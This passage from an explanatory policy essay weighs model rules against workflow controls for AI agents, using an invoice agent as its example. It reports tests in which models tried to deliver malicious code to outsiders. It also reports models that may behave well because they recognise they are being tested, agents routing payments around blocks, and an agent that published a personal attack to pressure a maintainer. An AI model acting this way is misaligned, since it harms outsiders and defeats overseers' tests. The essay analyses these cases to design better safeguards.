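The researchers also put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or less, and two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, never did in these tests.

The rate ranged from zero to 60% across models given the same scenarios, which is probably the best evidence against fully replacing rules on models with workflow controls. If anything similar holds for office work, a company could reduce its risk more by choosing another model than by adding another control, but only if somebody had measured the difference. A developer or a public institute would have to do that, because a company such as a furniture maker can't run the experiment itself.

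The results also support workflow controls. When Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't go through with an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so obstacles evidently work. But that means GPT-5.5's score of zero may be due more to the difficulty of the attack than to restraint, and the model might do worse if an attack were easier.

It is also unclear why newer Anthropic models did so much better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested. Those models raised that possibility much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results of its tool calls were fabricated, so it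 may have treated the exercise as unreal.

### How far do the tests apply to ordinary business?

These percentages do not predict how often an invoice agent will misbehave, because the agents were given hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and the developers' filters against cyberattacks were off. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. UK AISI says the configurations it tested are not commercially available and it has no clear indication of similar activity outside tests.

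The missing filters matter less for the furniture maker than for Hugging Face. These filters are meant to detect cyberattacks, so even if they were on, they would probably not flag an agent that pays a blocked invoice through the refund tool.

Models' responses to impossible tasks could well carry over to office work. For instance, if an invoice is overdue but no order exists, an invoice agent might ask the clerk, or it might create an order. Järviniemi and colleagues tested only cybersecurity challenges, so they offer no evidence on which is more likely. They do note that models sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. OpenAI reported signs of this in 0.76% of its internal traffic. An agent that thought a supplier was simulated might be less careful with the supplier's money.

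According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents in which its models had entered outsiders' systems, and no others as serious. This is only partly reassuring, because the transcripts came from tests, training and similar internal sources rather than from customers' use, and most of those agents may have had no way to reach an outsider. An earlier, narrower search had also missed one of the four incidents.

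At least one agent has attacked an outsider in ordinary use. According to Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. One case doesn't show how common such behaviour is, but this one involved neither a hacking exercise nor an unreleased model. A furniture maker whose agent can publish text should at least consider what it might write about a supplier who refuses a discount.

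### One fault in ten thousand companies

Suppose 10,000 companies run invoice agents on the same model, and each company has a 1% chance per year of losing €48,400 to a thief.

- If the companies fail independently, about 100 of them lose money in a typical year, for a total of €4.84 million.
- If all the losses come from one shared fault in the model, nobody loses anything in 99 years out of 100. In the other year, all 10,000 companies lose money at once, for a total of €484 million.

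The average yearly loss is the same in both cases. Each company also faces the same 1% risk, so it has the same reason to buy controls and can't tell from its own records which case it is in. But the second case could bankrupt an insurer or leave thousands of suppliers unpaid in one week. Lower payment caps would reduce the total loss, though every company would still be hit at once.

The developer can do more. It might find the fault before release, or it could give each update to 1% of customers first. If the fault showed up there in time, about 100 companies would lose €4.84 million and the other 9,900 would lose nothing. This works for faults that appear quickly, but a thief who discovered the weakness early could wait until every customer had the update.

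Workflow controls can share faults too. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. If thousands of furniture makers buy their payment checks from one system provider, a faulty update from that provider does as much damage as a faulty model. A law that replaced rules on models with compulsory controls could move the source of shared faults from the model's developer to the seller of the most popular control.

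### Whom do the furniture maker's controls protect?

A payment cap protects the furniture maker's own money, so the company has a good reason to set one. It has less reason to pay for controls that protect other people. Suppose cutting the agent off from the open internet would cost the company €8,000 a year in lost convenience, but would prevent an expected €3,000 in losses to the company and €20,000 in losses to other people. Everyone together would be €15,000 better off, but the company would be €5,000 worse off, so it would probably leave the connection on.

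Liability only partly corrects this because many claims are hard to prove. Contracts protect the timber merchant, and large customers can use them to insist on precautions. UK AISI advises organisations to require Cyber Essentials, a UK certificate of basic security, from all their suppliers. But a stranger who receives a malicious file from somebody else's agent has no contract through which to demand precautions.

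In both July incidents, the people at risk were strangers of this kind. OpenAI and AISI chose the settings and wanted the test results, while Hugging Face had an intruder in its systems and a software maintainer had to deal with fake reviewers. In the AISI case, outsiders also acted, unasked, as the last safeguard.

Many companies will cap their own spending without being required to, so lawmakers should focus more on limiting whom an agent may contact, what it may publish and which outside systems it may enter. Companies have weak reasons to set those limits themselves, just as an employer has weak reasons to pay for checks that protect applicants it will never hire.

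### When replacement is reasonable

A simple way to decide is to assume the model does the worst thing its tools allow, then ask whether the company could notice, repair and pay for the damage.

Suppose the furniture maker lets its invoice agent pay only existing suppliers at confirmed accounts, up to €200,000 a day in total. The agent can't run code or browse the internet, and it can write to suppliers only through fixed templates. If the model behaved as badly as possible, it could overpay real suppliers by up to €200,000 a day. The company would notice within days and could deduct most of the money from later invoices. The agent could also leave the timber merchant unpaid, but the merchant would complain and has a contract to rely on. Rules on the model would add little here, because the company could bear the worst outcome whichever model it used.

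Four conditions produce this result, and other agents meet fewer of them.

| Condition | Why it matters | Restricted invoice agent | Hiring agent | Coding agent with internet access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tools | Somebody can list everything the agent could do | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Reversible actions | The company can repair mistakes that it finds late | Mostly | No, once applicants have taken other jobs | Sometimes |
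| Limits enforced outside the model | The model's behaviour can't change them | Yes | Partly, since no software limit defines a fair ranking | Only with strong isolation |
| Losses stay inside the firm | The firm pays for its own weak controls | Mostly | No, applicants bear them | No, strangers may bear them |

The conditions depend on one another. Reversibility helps little if the losses fall on strangers who don't know whom to ask for a correction. A narrow set of tools is no longer narrow if one of them runs code, because code can do the work of many other tools. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions shouldn't count, because 16 clarifications had little effect on Mythos 5.

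Workflow controls are not enough for the coding agent or the hiring agent, for different reasons. With the coding agent, the main worry is that nobody can list all the routes by which it might reach an outsider. The hiring agent's tools are fairly harmless, but no software limit can make its rankings fair, so its developer and provider need to test for bias before the furniture maker begins its own sample checks.

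Even if every deployer met all four conditions, workflow controls would leave two gaps. First, ten thousand restricted agents with the same fault could together overpay €2 billion in a day. The companies might recover most of the money, but some could run out of cash first. Second, deployers' controls don't cover a developer's own tests.

### Dividing the work between developer, provider and deployer

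For agents that fail any of the conditions, a law could combine duties at several levels. One workable version would have four parts.

1. The developer tests how often the model follows hidden instructions, and how often it looks for a way around a block, in settings such as email, payments and coding. It gives system providers the results for each version and warns them before an update.
2. The provider builds a control interface into the product. Through it, the deployer can set caps, require confirmation of changed accounts, intercept a tool call before it takes effect, stop the agent and export a log. The riskiest permissions are off by default.
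3. The deployer has to use the interface, and a named manager answers for any control that it switches off.
4. The deployer reports serious blocked attempts to the provider, which passes the pattern to the developer. If the refund tool rejects an improper payment at one furniture maker, that is a near miss. If it happens at 300 companies in the week after an update, the developer has probably found a shared fault before anyone has lost money.

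The fourth part would work better if someone also investigated the causes. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents in which agents misbehave and to examine the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Investigators could find out whether the agents took the refund route because of their training, the provider's instructions or a badly designed tool, and therefore who has to fix the problem.

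Combining layers can greatly reduce the chance that a fraud succeeds. Suppose thieves send the furniture maker 200 forged emails in a year. The model follows one in 100, and the payment software, which has faults of its own, wrongly lets one in 100 through. With either layer alone, the chance that at least one forgery succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With both, each forgery has a one in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and the yearly chance falls to about 2%. To match that without the payment software, the developer would have to make its model a hundred times harder to fool.

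The calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently, which they wouldn't if the payment check relied on the same model. A law on control interfaces should therefore require the basic limits to work without relying on the model.

Test results alone would help the furniture maker much less, which fits Gardhouse and colleagues' doubts about relying on disclosure. A clerk who reads that a model followed hidden instructions in 1% of trials won't know whether that rate is good or what to do about it. The law could instead attach consequences to the rate. Above a set limit, for example, the provider would have to ship a product that never let text from an email change a payee. The furniture maker would then benefit from the test without having to understand it.

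Larger deployers may object that their own controls are already better than those in a standard interface. They could keep their controls as long as an inspector could test that these did the same job. Small deployers may accept every default and never look at the settings again, so for them the choice of defaults matters more than the rest of the interface.

The greatest risk in such a scheme is false reassurance. A model that recognises when it is being tested may get excellent results, and a furniture maker that sees them may raise its caps and drop its confirmation step. Poor results should therefore lead to stricter controls, but a company shouldn't be allowed to remove the basic ones because of good results. If the next model passes every test, the furniture maker might reasonably let it handle more complicated invoices, but its payment software should still reject payments to accounts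 that nobody has confirmed.
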